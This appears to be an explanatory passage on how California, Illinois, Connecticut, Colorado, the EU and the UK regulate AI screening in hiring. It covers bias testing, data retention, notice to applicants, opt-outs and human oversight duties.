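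California has two sets of rules. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. They don't require bias testing, but a court can consider how good and how recent an employer's tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Separate privacy rules apply to larger businesses from 1 January 2027. If a screener replaces human decisions, these businesses will have to tell applicants in advance, explain on request how it works, and usually offer an opt-out. A business can refuse the opt-out if it uses the screener only to assess ability to do the job, and the screener works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A sound evaluation would help the business show this.

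Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for race or another protected trait. Employers must also tell applicants that they use AI. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

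Colorado's rules are less settled. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that the state's AI act would take effect at the end of June and require employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The state had already postponed the act once, from February, so an employer with applicants there should confirm the act's current text and effective date before planning an evaluation.

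The EU's AI Act classes recruitment screening as high-risk, but the 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Suppliers will have to examine their data for bias, manage risks, design for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Employers will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they use it. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a screener may count as the supplier, and would then have to do the testing itself.

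UK employers that introduce AI screening will normally need to write a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to applicants and how the employer will reduce them. The ICO, the data protection regulator, expects employers and suppliers to check for accuracy and bias. It warned in its 2024 audit of suppliers that guessed gender or ethnicity isn't accurate enough for these checks. Since February 2026, employers that reject people without meaningful human involvement have had to tell them about the decision and let them contest it with a person. The Equality Act 2010 also bans practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act has no four-fifths rule, so employers can't treat a selection-rate ratio of 0.80 as safe.
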